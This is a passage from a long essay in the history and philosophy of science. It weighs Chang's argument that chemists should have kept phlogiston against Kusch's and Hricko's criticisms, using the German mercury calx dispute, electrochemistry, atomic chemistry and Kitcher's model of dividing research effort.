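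In his 2015 reply, Chang maintains that Lavoisier's victory was slow and incomplete. It was incomplete for caloric and the theory of acids, which many chemists never accepted or soon dropped. But the phlogiston debate was mainly about what calxes, metals and water consist of, and Lavoisier's side won on those questions almost everywhere within twenty years. That is fast for a change in a science's basic classification, and the change was even faster in France.

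### Lavoisier's campaign

Chemists could have changed sides quickly for bad reasons. Chang says that Lavoisier and his allies campaigned effectively by spreading their new names for substances and controlling the Paris Academy and a new journal, the *Annales de chimie*. In *Is Water H2O?* he calls the campaign "ruthless" and, according to Kusch, treats it as the main source of irrationality in the episode.

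Chang doesn't think the campaign explains everything. Established chemists could see what the new names were for, and some found them merely irritating. If fashion had been the main cause, phlogiston should have come back after Lavoisier's execution, when his group slowly broke up. It didn't, and Chang attributes this to the long rise of compositionism. In 2015 he accepted more causes, including social factors and the convenience of Lavoisier's scheme, but he still considered compositionism important.

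Kusch complains that Chang's account of the two sides repeats what the phlogistonists said about their opponents. He calls this "actors' sociology", by which he means the unflattering explanations that people in a controversy give for each other's beliefs. In Chang's book the phlogistonists are "mature" amateurs who work with cheap equipment, while Lavoisier is "immature" and "dogmatic", needs government money, and makes his whole side say the same thing.

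Some of this is inaccurate. Lavoisier paid for most of his instruments himself, and Cavendish and Kirwan were also very rich. Priestley had a wealthy patron, the Earl of Shelburne, a laboratory valued at £600 in 1793, and commercial interests in scientific instruments. Lavoisier's closest allies disagreed with him in public, sometimes in works they had written together, and the historian Seymour Mauskopf found the exchange with Kirwan respectful on all sides. Priestley had his own publicist, Jean Hyacinthe de Magellan, who helped him build an international network of experimenters. According to the historian Frederic Holmes, Priestley also started the myth that Lavoisier was a clumsy experimenter who lived off other people's discoveries.

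Kusch is right that Chang's portrait is unfair, but this affects Chang's argument less than Kusch suggests, because whether Priestley was modest doesn't matter to the theory of calxes. It would matter if Chang had exaggerated how much Lavoisier needed the phlogistonists' experiments, since that is Chang's best example of a benefit from rivalry. But that example still holds, because Lavoisier did learn from Cavendish's assistant about the water he had missed.

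### The German dispute over mercury calx

Germany is a good place to study how chemists changed sides, because Lavoisier could influence appointments and journals in Paris but not in Halle or Hameln. The historian Karl Hufbauer gave the standard account in 1982, which Kusch follows. Kleinert (1995), in *La diffusion des idées de Lavoisier dans le monde scientifique*, adds many of the dates.

German chemists had followed Lavoisier's work since 1783, and several repeated his experiments on water and confirmed the results without giving up phlogiston. They complained that he had replaced one doubtful substance with others, such as caloric. Some thought the choice hardly mattered. In 1785 the Austrian Johann Andreas Scherer told readers how to translate his own book into Lavoisier's theory, in case chemists adopted it. Readers should replace "phlogiston" with "dephlogisticated air", and wherever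 he said that an acid takes phlogiston from a metal, they should say that the metal takes this air from the acid.

German chemists split into two camps over Lavoisier's textbook of 1789. In Berlin, the pharmacist Sigismund Friedrich Hermbstädt changed sides almost immediately. He translated the book in 1792, and in his introduction he accused phlogistonists of vanity and self-satisfaction. His main opponents were Gren, a professor at Halle, and the pharmacists Westrumb and Wiegleb.

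The two camps came to argue about a single experiment. Mercury simmered for a long time in an open vessel turns into a red calx. Lavoisier had heated this calx more strongly and obtained mercury and oxygen, which he took as proof that the calx is a compound of the two. By modern atomic weights, 100 grams of the calx yield about 92.6 grams of mercury and 7.4 grams of oxygen.

Early in 1790 Gren announced that the calx gives off no oxygen if it is fresh or properly dried. He said that other chemists had used calx that had absorbed water from the air, and that heating had turned some of this water into gas. Lavoisier had never said whether his calx was fresh. Few people noticed Gren's claim until the end of the year, when Johann Göttling, a chemist at Jena, called it an important discovery. About six months later Westrumb repeated the experiment and found water vapour but no oxygen, and Gren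 then found the vapour too.

For about a year, the three phlogistonists used this result to attack Lavoisier's whole system. Wiegleb called oxygen a chimera. Westrumb said that if the new chemistry had been born on 1 August 1774, people would remember 7 June 1792 as the day it died.

Hermbstädt, his Berlin colleague Klaproth and others heated the calx many times and found oxygen in every trial. They also tried to show that fresh calx behaves the same as calx kept in a bottle. By the end of 1792 the phlogistonists had come to admit that oxygen appeared, but they said it came from a reaction between the calx and absorbed water and had never been part of the calx.

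They proposed a decisive two-stage test. The experimenter would first drive all the water out of the calx and then heat the rest until it turned into mercury. If he did the first stage properly, they said, no oxygen would appear in the second. The Berlin chemists could not pass this test, because whenever they found oxygen in the second stage, their opponents could say that the first had failed.

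In 1793 Hermbstädt broke the deadlock by arranging his experiments to fit the phlogistonists' design and using some calx that Westrumb had made. He again obtained oxygen, and its weight equalled the weight the calx had lost. He sent his opponents some of his own calx and invited them to check his results. Thirteen people, including the naturalist Alexander von Humboldt, watched one series of trials. Physicists, doctors, senior officials and students of the phlogistonists also attended his demonstrations. Hermbstädt published the results in the *Intelligenzblatt*, a widely read paper that his opponents had used against Lavoisier, and declared 3 April 1793 to be phlogiston's second day of death.

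The phlogistonists at first criticised the experiments and the use of witnesses who were not chemists, but most stopped resisting within months. In October the Belgian chemist Jean-Baptiste van Mons suggested that they had found no oxygen because they had already driven it out of their calx by drying it at such high temperatures. This explanation, as Kleinert reports it, is incomplete, because calx that has lost all its oxygen is liquid mercury, and an experimenter would notice that his red powder had gone.

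### The experimenters' regress

Like the dispute over Lavoisier's gun barrel, this was an experimenters' regress, a term Collins introduced. Scientists usually check a procedure by seeing whether it gives the right result. For example, anyone who knows the temperature at which water boils can test a thermometer in boiling water. People cannot use this check if they disagree about the right result, as Hermbstädt and Westrumb did.

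Collins holds that more experiments of the same kind cannot end such a deadlock, and that only agreement on whom to trust can. Kusch thinks the mercury dispute ended this way, and that Chang overlooks such cases because he considers only experiments whose results both sides accepted. Chang had written that there was nothing very sociological in Hufbauer's account, but Kusch replies that it is full of social facts. The leading chemists of Protestant Germany regarded one another as the proper judges of chemical questions. They also distrusted theory, so they were willing to let one experiment decide. Both sides made Lavoisier's reliability the issue, and Hermbstädt then won partly by appealing to non-chemists.

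Hermbstädt's success depended on trust, but he earned much of it with sensible controls. He used calx from Westrumb's own laboratory to answer the objection that the Berlin samples were unusual. An opponent's student could see whether the drying was careless. The weight of the gas also matched the weight the calx had lost, which made it unlikely that the oxygen came from somewhere else. Like most experimental evidence, this was not logically conclusive. Westrumb could still have insisted that some water remained, but that excuse became less and less plausible.

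The Germans nevertheless gave the experiment too much importance. Priestley had discovered dephlogisticated air by heating this same calx, so British phlogistonists already accepted the fact that Gren denied. Cavendish's theory of 1784 explains it easily. The water in the calx gives up phlogiston to the earthy part, which becomes mercury, and the water becomes dephlogisticated air. The experiment showed that Lavoisier had observed correctly and that Gren and Westrumb's objection to him was wrong, but it gave no logical reason to reject Cavendish's version of phlogiston.

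### Reasons to trust Lavoisier's side

The German case leads to Kusch's main argument against Chang. Kusch grants, for the sake of argument, that experiments and theory alone did not compel chemists to give up phlogiston, but says it does not follow that they should have kept both systems. By the 1780s or 1790s, they also had overwhelmingly good "indirect" reasons to prefer Lavoisier's. Nobody can repeat every experiment, so scientists must judge whom to believe. They look at how often someone has been right before, where he works, what his colleagues think of him and whether his plans for the field are plausible. Kusch denies that relying on these social facts is irrational. He thinks Chang wrongly treats social explanations of belief as rivals to explanations by good reasons.

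In his report for the Prussian academy on Lavoisier's textbook, Klaproth wrote that the new system's rapid and general approval by European chemists created a strong presumption in its favour. He added that anyone who studied the system carefully would easily be convinced of it. He treated other chemists' approval as a reason to expect the system to be right, but still thought that conviction required study.

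Kusch also criticises Chang for listing the chemists who resisted without discussing why any others converted, though several converts wrote down their reasons. The criticism is fair. Kirwan, for example, said he gave up phlogiston because no experiment supported his account of fixed air, which suggests that he did not simply give in to propaganda.

But "overwhelmingly good" is too strong. Kusch's evidence for the claim comes from Germany alone, and he calls his own sociological account only a "proof of concept". The evidence mainly concerns whether Lavoisier reported experiments accurately, and he could have done that while misinterpreting the results. He wrongly believed, for example, that muriatic acid contains oxygen, and chemists who trusted him on everything would have believed it too.

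Indirect reasons also become weaker when people copy one another. If many of the 24 French authors who declared their support in the 1790s did so because 45 others already had, then the 69 supporters did not all judge independently. Professional standing was a particularly poor guide in Paris, where Lavoisier's allies influenced who acquired it. In Prussia, Klaproth and Hermbstädt taught at several schools, and Kleinert says that a whole generation of chemists, pharmacists and engineers grew up with the new system. Their acceptance of it is weak evidence of how they would have judged the alternatives, which few of them had studied seriously.

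So a chemist in 1793 had good indirect reasons to believe Lavoisier's reports. Together with the direct evidence, those reasons probably also justified believing his account of calxes. The chemist had weaker reasons to accept the whole system.

### Does believing one theory mean dropping the other?

Even if Kusch is right, and every chemist in 1795 should have believed Lavoisier, it does not follow that every chemist should have stopped working on phlogiston. People often have reason to investigate an idea they think is probably false, because it might be true or might lead to something useful. Chang recommends cultivating systems that serve different aims and considering any theory with a reasonable chance of being right, even if its rival is better supported. Kusch's argument therefore weakens Chang's claim that there was no clear reason to favour either side, but weakens his recommendation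 much less.

Some indirect reasons do bear on whether to continue a line of work. Chemists who repeatedly announce results that nobody else can obtain are a poor investment, and after 1793 a patron would have had reason to doubt Westrumb's next paper on mercury calx. Which programme has the better plans also matters when deciding where to put money and students. But these reasons count against particular people and projects, and would not have counted against a careful experimenter who wanted to develop Cavendish's theory.

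Kusch also objects that the chemists never had separate sets of pure reasons for and against phlogiston. They had a mixture of data, skill, tradition, religion and trust, and he thinks it is hard to base advice about pluralism on such a mixture. It is hard, but anyone who advises chemists to support only the winning system has to rely on the same mixture.

In his 2015 reply, Chang denies that chemists had overwhelmingly good reasons to trust Lavoisier and his allies over the phlogistonists. He agrees with Kusch that the Chemical Revolution needs a good social history that also evaluates what people did, but he wants it to leave room for individuals and smaller communities to decide differently. He could have conceded more about trust without giving up his pluralism, since a community may have good reasons to let a few members work on something most others disbelieve.

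Gren did something like this after his defeat. He publicly accepted Lavoisier's system and explained its advantages in a textbook of 1797, but complained that it gave light no role and could not explain light that appeared without oxygen. This was a real gap in Lavoisier's chemistry, and Gren kept phlogiston to fill it, using the chemist Jeremias Richter's idea that light is a compound of caloric and phlogiston. In this theory, burning phosphorus combines with oxygen to form an acid, as Lavoisier held, while its phlogiston joins some of the caloric from the oxygen gas and escapes as light. Red light contains more caloric, and blue and violet light contain more phlogiston. Phlogiston did not fill the gap, and Kleinert says that chemists had abandoned the theory at the latest by the time physicists came to regard light as a wave.

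## What would chemistry have gained by keeping phlogiston?

Gren's attempt to explain light with phlogiston failed, but Chang thinks chemists could have achieved a good deal by continuing to work with phlogiston. In his 2014 lecture in Lisbon, he says that science "lost something when it killed phlogiston". He means that chemists may have discarded explanations they already had, and may also have delayed later discoveries, including that of the electron. Historians can check the first claim against what people wrote at the time. The second is much harder to support, because nobody can observe a nineteenth century in which phlogiston survived.

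### Why metals are alike

The idea that something from the fire makes a metal metallic is older than Stahl. Allchin, in *Rekindling Phlogiston*, an account of teaching the theory to modern schoolchildren, suggests that early metalworkers believed it because polished metal looks like firelight. Phlogiston chemists used the idea to explain why metals are alike. Lavoisier treated each metal as a separate element and had no explanation to replace theirs.

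How much chemists lost here depends on how well phlogiston explained the shared properties of metals. In a late defence of the theory, Priestley listed phosphorus and sulphur beside the metals as compounds of phlogiston and a "base". But sulphur is brittle and does not conduct electricity. If phlogiston makes things metallic, sulphur ought to be a metal. A phlogistonist could reply that phlogiston has this effect only when it joins a metallic earth, but then the explanation also depends on the earth, and the theory left unexplained what is special about metallic earths. The theory held that metals share an ingredient that charcoal can supply, but it did not explain how that ingredient makes a metal shine.

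Physicists explained why metals resemble one another only after J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897. In 1900 Paul Drude proposed that some of the electrons in a metal move freely through the whole piece. In later versions of his theory, these electrons carry current, reflect light, and hold the atoms together even when a hammer pushes one layer past another. Chemists had therefore gone without an explanation for more than a century, which makes this the clearest Kuhn loss in the episode. The modern account, like the old one, gives all metals a common feature. But sulphur also contains electrons, and it differs from metals because its electrons are not free to move, a distinction that has no counterpart in phlogiston theory.

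### The heat and light of a fire

Hutton, one of Chang's die-hards, accepted oxygen but thought it left the light and heat of burning unexplained. Allchin's *Phlogiston After Oxygen* describes how Hutton ranked Lavoisier's discovery among the greatest in physics and still defended phlogiston in 1792 and 1794. Hutton agreed that when coal burns, its carbon combines with oxygen to make fixed air, and disputed only Lavoisier's account of the great quantity of light and heat that appears. In his view, plants store sunlight as phlogiston, coal keeps it because coal was once plants, and burning releases it. He used Lavoisier's terms to follow the carbon, and phlogiston to follow what biologists now call the flow of energy. His friend Joseph Black, who had gone over to the French theory, also admitted that it "takes almost no notice of light".

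Chemists at the time knew the faults of Lavoisier's caloric theory of heat. Chang notes that Thomas Thomson listed them in a popular textbook in 1802, including the fact that some gases condense when they combine yet give out little heat. In modern terms, the heat of a fire depends on the chemical bonds in the fuel, the oxygen and the products, so both Hutton, who put it all in the fuel, and Lavoisier, who put it all in the gas, were wrong. Hutton's view had the advantage of explaining where fuel comes from.

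Chemists recovered this explanation sooner than the one about metals. Physicists established the conservation of energy in the 1840s, and by 1864 the chemist Alexander Crum Brown could write that potential energy was what earlier chemists had meant by phlogiston. He regretted that Lavoisier's side had "destroyed so much of what was good in the old system". The astronomer John Herschel had written in 1830 that phlogiston impeded the progress of science. Herschel was writing before physicists had the concept of energy, which probably explains much of the difference between his view and Crum Brown's.

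Keeping phlogiston probably would not have brought the concept of energy any earlier. Allchin describes the Chemical Revolution as a change of focus, in which chemists pursued the questions a balance could answer and neglected questions about energy that were "relatively intractable" at the time. If those questions were intractable, keeping phlogiston might have kept chemists aware of them but would not have given anyone the means to answer them. Physicists needed careful measurements of how much work produces how much heat, and they could make these without any view about what metals lose when they burn.

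### Chang's route to the electron

Chang's larger claim is that keeping phlogiston could have led to earlier discoveries about electricity. He asks his audience to imagine chemists and physicists throughout the nineteenth century believing that metals are full of phlogiston and that phlogiston is somehow connected with electricity. They would have tried to get it out. They might have shone ultraviolet light, which physicists knew of by 1802, on a metal and discovered the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Or they might have tried to pass phlogiston between two metal plates, pumping out the air to help it across. That would have produced cathode rays, which are streams of electrons. Either way, Chang says, the discovery of the electron "wouldn't have been left to J. J. Thomson and others 100 years later". According to Kusch, Chang's book adds radioactivity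 to the discoveries that phlogiston might have brought forward.

The views of two later chemists support Chang's case. William Odling, a leading theoretical chemist of Victorian Britain, gave a lecture called "On the revived Theory of Phlogiston" at the Royal Institution on 28 April 1871. According to Chang, Odling thought the phlogistonists had been moving towards a chemistry based on energy until Lavoisier's triumph stopped them. The American chemist Gilbert Newton Lewis, who did pioneering work on electrons in chemical bonds, compared phlogiston with electrons. Lewis (1926) wrote in *The Anatomy of Science* that chemists had only recently realised that reduction and oxidation are the gain or loss of an almost weightless substance, "which we do not call phlogiston but electrons".

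Odling and Lewis could see the resemblance because other people had already discovered energy and electrons without phlogiston. Chang therefore also needs evidence that people connected phlogiston with electricity in the eighteenth century. At least 23 writers of that century did, including Priestley, and in 1780 the apothecary John Elliott even proposed renaming phlogiston "electron". The name shows little, because Elliott's word and the modern one both come from the Greek for amber, which attracts light objects when rubbed. But the link led to experiments. Allchin dates the first suggestion of it to 1758, and by 1774 experimenters were using electricity to turn calxes into metals, as charcoal does.

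### Aluminium and iron ore

The comparison with electrons extends even to thermite, a reaction that chemists discovered only in 1893. In one of Allchin's lessons, a teacher ignited a mixture of aluminium and iron ore, and molten iron dripped out of a flower pot. A phlogistonist could have explained this easily. The aluminium gives its phlogiston to the iron calx, which becomes iron, while the aluminium becomes a calx. Some phlogiston escapes as light and heat.

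In modern terms the reaction is Fe₂O₃ + 2Al → 2Fe + Al₂O₃. Each aluminium atom loses three electrons and each iron atom in the ore gains three, so six electrons move from the aluminium to the iron. The phlogistonist is right about the direction of the transfer and that the thing transferred weighs almost nothing. When 160 grams of ore react with 54 grams of aluminium, the electrons that move weigh about three thousandths of a gram.

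But 48 grams of oxygen move the other way, from the iron to the aluminium, and the phlogistonist leaves this out when he says that a calx plus phlogiston makes a metal. Adding electrons to iron ore is not enough to make iron, because the oxygen also has to leave. A calx as a whole doesn't lack electrons either, because the oxygen in the aluminium calx holds the ones that the aluminium lost. The comparison between phlogiston and electrons is even looser for charcoal, because carbon shares electrons with oxygen when it burns instead of transferring them completely.

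The heat is a further problem. If the ore is copper oxide instead, the equation is 3CuO + 2Al → 3Cu + Al₂O₃. Again the aluminium loses six electrons, but the reaction makes about 1,190 kilojoules of energy available where iron ore makes about 840. *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage* raised this difficulty in reply to a writer named Habashi, who had identified phlogiston with electrons in 2006. The reply proposes a formula instead:

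phlogiston = number of electrons × Faraday constant × voltage

The Faraday constant is the charge on one mole of electrons, about 96,485 coulombs, and the voltage is what a battery based on the reaction would produce. For six moles of electrons, about 1.45 volts gives the figure for iron ore, and about 2.06 volts gives the figure for copper oxide.

This formula measures energy, so it supports Odling's comparison more than Lewis's. It also departs from the old theory, because the voltage depends on both substances. Phlogiston was supposed to be an ingredient of the aluminium, and the amount of an ingredient in a piece of aluminium cannot depend on which ore it is later mixed with.

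| What phlogiston was supposed to do | Do electrons do it? | Does energy do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pass from the aluminium to the iron | Yes | No |
| Be in the aluminium in a fixed amount | Yes, three per atom to give away | No, it depends on the ore |
| Come out as light and heat | No | Yes |
| Turn a calx into metal just by joining it | No, oxygen must leave | No |

No single thing in modern chemistry does everything phlogiston was supposed to do. Phlogistonists had nevertheless noticed a real pattern, in solutions as well as in furnaces. Chang describes how Scheele found that "manganese", a mineral now called manganese dioxide, dissolved only partly in acid alone but completely when he added sugar, which he thought was rich in phlogiston. In modern terms, the sugar gives electrons to the manganese, making it soluble. Scheele could usefully predict which substances would help, even if he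 was wrong about what they supplied.

### Would anyone have followed the route?

Kusch accepts that many eighteenth-century authors connected phlogiston with electricity, but he calls their ideas "a very mixed bag". They disagreed about what electricity and phlogiston were, and most of their ideas conflicted with those of Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley. Only the weightless versions of phlogiston resemble electrons, which rules out Kirwan's gas. Kusch adds that Odling and Lewis, who commented only briefly, ignored this variety and compared modern science with an idealized phlogiston theory.

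His best evidence is Martinus van Marum, the leading expert on the links between electricity and phlogiston, who was better placed than anyone to take the steps Chang imagines. In 1785 van Marum decided that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. One man's choice does not prove that phlogiston research would have led nowhere, and van Marum could not have known about electrons. But he did not see a promising line of work in phlogiston, and Chang's story requires that people like him did.

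The philosopher Jonathon Hricko doubts the story for a different reason. In *Scientific Rationality* (2017), he argues that several prominent phlogistonists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen in the late eighteenth century, and that this view was fairly well entrenched by the early nineteenth. If so, a chemist in 1802 who believed in phlogiston would have had no reason to try to extract it from metals with ultraviolet light, because he could already get it by dropping zinc into acid and store it in a jar. Hricko concludes that the benefits Chang hopes for were unlikely.

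This is a strong objection to the story as Chang tells it, but not to every version of phlogiston. In 1784 Cavendish preferred the theory that inflammable air was a compound of phlogiston and water, and Hutton thought phlogiston was a form of fixed light that no balance could detect. Chang could argue that chemists should have kept one of these versions. But nobody in 1800 had grounds to expect that the weightless version would lead to the electron, and Chang can pick it now because he knows what Thomson found.

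Historians call this kind of reasoning Whiggish, meaning that it reads the past as a path to the present. To avoid it, Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, proposes a test based on the operations scientists used to identify what an old term referred to. When Cavendish dissolved a metal in acid and collected the gas, he had hydrogen in his vessel, so it is fair to say that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen. Hricko thinks it is Whiggish to say that it sometimes referred to free electrons. Chang has defended judging past science from the present, against Herbert Butterfield's warning that historians who do so fall into anachronism. His defence works well for deciding which old ideas are worth another look today, but less well for predicting what people in 1800 would have done, because they did not know what came later.

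Hricko thinks it was rational to eliminate phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it, because a choice can sometimes be rational without being required. His earlier draft, *Phlogiston as a Case Study of Scientific Rationality* (Hricko 2014), considers how keeping phlogiston could have slowed science down as well as helped it. One possible harm is that chemists who thought every metal contains hydrogen would have spent years looking for hydrogen that is not there.

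If Hricko is right, Chang is wrong to say that chemists "should not have abandoned phlogiston", at least if he means that each of them made a mistake. Chang can still say that the profession would have done better if a few chemists had kept working on phlogiston. Whether that is true depends on whether sciences generally benefit from dividing effort among rival systems, and on whether phlogiston in particular would have been worth the effort.

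### Evidence about a history that did not happen

Chang says that counterfactual history is difficult to write. That is no reason to avoid it, since anyone who says that Lavoisier sped up chemistry is also making a counterfactual claim. But some counterfactual claims have much better support than others.

Kusch reasonably requires, at minimum, that the idea had a "realistic chance" of being noticed and developed at the time. The next steps must also follow from what people then believed and be possible with the equipment they had. It helps to ask what delayed the actual discovery, because having the idea earlier might have saved time only if chemists were waiting for an idea rather than for equipment such as a better pump.

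Heinrich Hertz discovered the photoelectric effect by accident in 1887 while studying electric sparks. The next year, Wilhelm Hallwachs used a gold-leaf electroscope, an instrument dating from the 1780s, to show that ultraviolet light makes a negatively charged zinc plate lose its charge. Someone with the equipment available in the first decade of the nineteenth century could have done much the same experiment. But they would have had to be looking for a loss of electric charge, and a chemist who thought phlogiston was hydrogen would have had no reason to do so. Even if a chemist had seen the plate lose its charge, that would not have shown that particles were leaving it.

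Cathode rays are a weaker example for Chang. Physicists found them in the late 1850s, in glass tubes that Heinrich Geissler had emptied with a new kind of mercury pump, and Chang's phlogiston chemists would have needed a pump nearly as good. Physicists then argued about the rays for almost forty years before Thomson's measurements persuaded them that the rays consist of particles much lighter than atoms. A belief in phlogiston might have led some of them to think of a light substance sooner, but they would still have had to make the measurements.

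The best evidence of what chemists would have done with phlogiston is how they used the idea when they had it. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle used the newly invented battery to turn water into hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen appeared at one wire and the oxygen at the other, and in later experiments the wires were as much as three feet apart. If the battery was splitting single particles of water, it was hard to explain how the two halves got so far apart. Johann Wilhelm Ritter, whom Chang counts among Lavoisier's new opponents, proposed that negative electricity joins with water at the negative wire to make hydrogen, so the water is not split. Cavendish had said that hydrogen is water joined with phlogiston. Together, the two claims imply that phlogiston is negative electricity. George Smith Gibbes said nearly this in 1809, when he claimed that phlogiston is the principle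 of the negative side of the battery. Chemists now say that electrons from the negative wire turn water into hydrogen, leaving an alkali behind.

So the connection Chang needs did exist in print and had some experimental support, which answers part of Kusch's objection. But Ritter had also discovered ultraviolet light, in 1801. With the light, the battery and a theory in which negative electricity enters into chemical compounds, he had most of what he needed to find the photoelectric effect, and he did not find it. He died in 1810, at 33, and a larger group with more time might have done better, but his failure still makes Chang's chain of discoveries look less natural.

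Phlogiston chemistry's past fruitfulness is also indirect evidence of what keeping it would have gained. *Air and Water*, a chapter on Cavendish's chemistry, says that phlogiston chemistry did not anticipate the discovery of the new gases but could accommodate them. Priestley's reduction of lead calx in inflammable air is an exception, because he predicted the result. One such success is a reason to expect a few more, but a weak reason to expect that phlogiston chemistry would have led to the electron.

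Chang would have had chemists keep phlogiston alongside oxygen. He blames the "exclusive and dogmatic adoption" of Lavoisier's chemistry, not the chemistry itself. Work on composition would have gone ahead with nearly as many people. But an earlier discovery of the electron would have been less likely with only a handful of chemists working on phlogiston.

There is better evidence for a smaller gain. In a 1774 paper, Scheele described treating his manganese mineral with muriatic acid and obtaining a poisonous yellow-green gas, now called chlorine. He named it "dephlogisticated muriatic acid" because he thought the mineral had taken phlogiston out of the acid. If phlogiston is hydrogen, as Kirwan believed, the name is right, because chlorine is muriatic acid without its hydrogen. Lavoisier's side insisted that the gas was muriatic acid with oxygen added, and Davy did not challenge them until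 1810. Scheele's better idea was already in print and needed no new apparatus. It also fits the version of phlogiston that Hricko thinks chemists would have kept. A few chemists who held on to that version might have saved the others about twenty years, though they would probably also have kept believing that sulphur contains hydrogen.

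## Does a science do better when it keeps several systems alive?

One case would not justify a policy for every science, even if Scheele's account of chlorine could have saved chemists twenty years. Chang supports his policy with two nineteenth-century episodes in which scientists kept several approaches going and did well. Philosophers have also built mathematical models of how a research community should divide its effort, which help show when a second approach is worth the effort.

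### A century of disagreement about electrolysis

Scientists spent the nineteenth century trying to explain why, when Nicholson and Carlisle passed a current through water, hydrogen appeared at one wire and oxygen at another some distance away. Chang calls this the distance problem. Ritter's solution was that the current does not split water at all. Lavoisier's followers did not welcome this and had to find another explanation.

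The most popular theory came from Theodor von Grotthuss. He imagined a chain of water particles stretching between the wires, each with a positive hydrogen end and a negative oxygen end, lined up like small magnets. The negative wire pulls the hydrogen off the nearest particle and releases it as gas. The oxygen left behind takes the hydrogen from the next particle, whose oxygen takes the next hydrogen, and so on along the chain until an oxygen is left over at the positive wire. The new particles then turn round and the process repeats. On this theory, the two gases come from different particles of water, so nothing has to travel far.

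In the 1830s Michael Faraday criticised all the existing theories and proposed a complicated one based on his own idea of force. Rudolf Clausius thought that water must contain every possible combination of its atoms, including single atoms of hydrogen and oxygen. Scientists agreed on an answer only around 1900, when they accepted that dissolved substances break up into ions, charged particles that move freely in the liquid. Gordin credits this solution to Svante Arrhenius's work in the 1880s.

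Chang says that electrochemistry flourished during this long dispute, and that arguing helped make electrochemists a community. He concludes that they were "entirely rational not to settle on one theory in that situation". He is right, but a monist can agree, because a monist who lacks the evidence to choose between two theories will also wait for more.

It is harder to show that the disagreement helped. By Chang's account, experimental methods became fairly stable and uniform in these decades. Shared methods could explain the field's success equally well, and so could the battery, which gave experimenters new effects to study regardless of what they believed about water. The uniform methods also make this an odd example of several systems of practice, because if electrochemists did the same experiments to answer the same question, they had one system with several hypotheses.

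Clausius's work is the best evidence that the disagreement was useful. In 1857 he objected that if the current had to split particles, as Grotthuss thought, a very weak current should not pass at all, yet experimenters found that it could. Clausius therefore proposed that some particles had already split by chance, which was a step towards free ions. He improved on a rival theory by finding its weak point, as Chang says competitors do. But scientists who share a system also criticise one another's hypotheses, so the example does not show that a field needs separate systems.

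### Five ways of doing atomic chemistry

Chemists took about fifty years to agree that water is H₂O. John Dalton, who introduced the atomic theory into chemistry, drew it as HO. Water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. An oxygen atom is therefore about eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom if the formula is HO, and about sixteen times as heavy if it is H₂O. Chemists could not decide between the formulas by weighing because they could not count the atoms.

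Chang finds at least five systems of practice among the chemists who worked on such questions.

| System | What its chemists did | What they wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | Measured the weights in which substances combine | The composition of each substance by weight |
| Electrochemical | Decomposed substances with batteries and ranked the elements by the wire they appeared at | Why atoms combine, explained by electrical attraction |
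| Volume and weight | Measured the volumes of gases as well as their weights | How many atoms of each kind a molecule contains |
| Substitution and types | Replaced one part of an organic compound with another | How to classify compounds |
| Geometric | Worked from ideas about crystals | The real shapes of molecules |

Amedeo Avogadro, who founded the volume and weight system, assumed that equal volumes of any gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Two volumes of hydrogen combine with one of oxygen, which suggests the formula H₂O. One volume of oxygen should then produce one volume of steam, but experimenters obtained two. Avogadro therefore proposed that each oxygen molecule is a pair of atoms that splits between two molecules of water. In modern symbols, the reaction is 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. Chemists in the electrochemical system objected that two oxygen atoms have the same charge and should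 repel each other.

Organic chemists, who were mainly trying to classify compounds, also found support for H₂O. Alexander Williamson treated alcohol as water with one hydrogen replaced by an ethyl group, and ether as water with both replaced. This scheme makes sense only if water has two hydrogens to replace. By the 1860s the idea of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form, let chemists combine the last three systems in the table. They agreed on H₂O, with atomic weights of 1 for hydrogen and 16 for oxygen.

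Atomic chemistry is better evidence for Chang than electrolysis. People who measured gases and people who modified organic compounds had different methods and aims, and both contributed to the result. Choosing one system early might also have gone badly. If chemists in the 1820s had settled on the system that explained the most, they might well have chosen the electrochemical one, whose theory seemed to rule out Avogadro's paired atoms.

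However, the electrochemical system also supplied the objection that made Avogadro's answer hard to accept, so having several systems may have both helped and delayed the agreement. Schummer also doubts how separate the five systems were. If chemists moved freely between them, the episode supports using several methods rather than maintaining several schools.

Chang adds that agreement had a drawback, because structural chemists stopped trying to explain how and why bonds form and break. Electrochemists who still cared about that question joined people studying heat and molecular motion to create physical chemistry. By his account, chemistry therefore went from one set of imperfect systems to another.

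These episodes show that a field can flourish without agreement. A historian would have to compare many fields, including ones in which rival schools achieved little, to find out whether disagreement generally helps. Kuhn thought the earliest Greek philosophers achieved little because they spent their energy arguing with one another.

Chang also argues in *Is Water H2O?* that science has matured enough to give up the belief in one truth. In *Scientific Pluralism – A call for Action?*, a master's thesis that Kusch supervised, Veigl (2016) objects that this argument for pluralism is circular because Chang describes a mature science as a pluralist one.

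### Ten researchers and two programmes

Philip Kitcher thought chemists were right to follow Lavoisier, but he also thought it was "no bad thing" that Priestley refused. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks readers to imagine that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the figures. If every chemist worked on the better-supported theory, they would all change sides as soon as they heard. Each chemist's decision would be reasonable, but a tiny difference in the evidence would have redirected the whole field, and Kitcher calls such a community badly run.

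In an invented example, ten researchers can each work on programme A or programme B, only one of which can be right. With *n* people, A has a 0.6(1 − 0.8ⁿ) chance of success and B has a 0.3(1 − 0.8ⁿ) chance. A is therefore twice as likely to succeed as B with the same number of people, and each person added to a programme raises its chance by less than the one before. Because the two programmes cannot both succeed, the chance that either does is the sum of their separate chances.

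| People on A | People on B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Total | Total if a programme needs six people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0 |

If everyone works on A, the field has a 54 per cent chance of success. If three of them move to B, the chance rises to 62 per cent. The tenth person on A adds less than 2 percentage points, while the first person on B adds 6, so moving people to B improves the field's chance of success until another move would add nothing.

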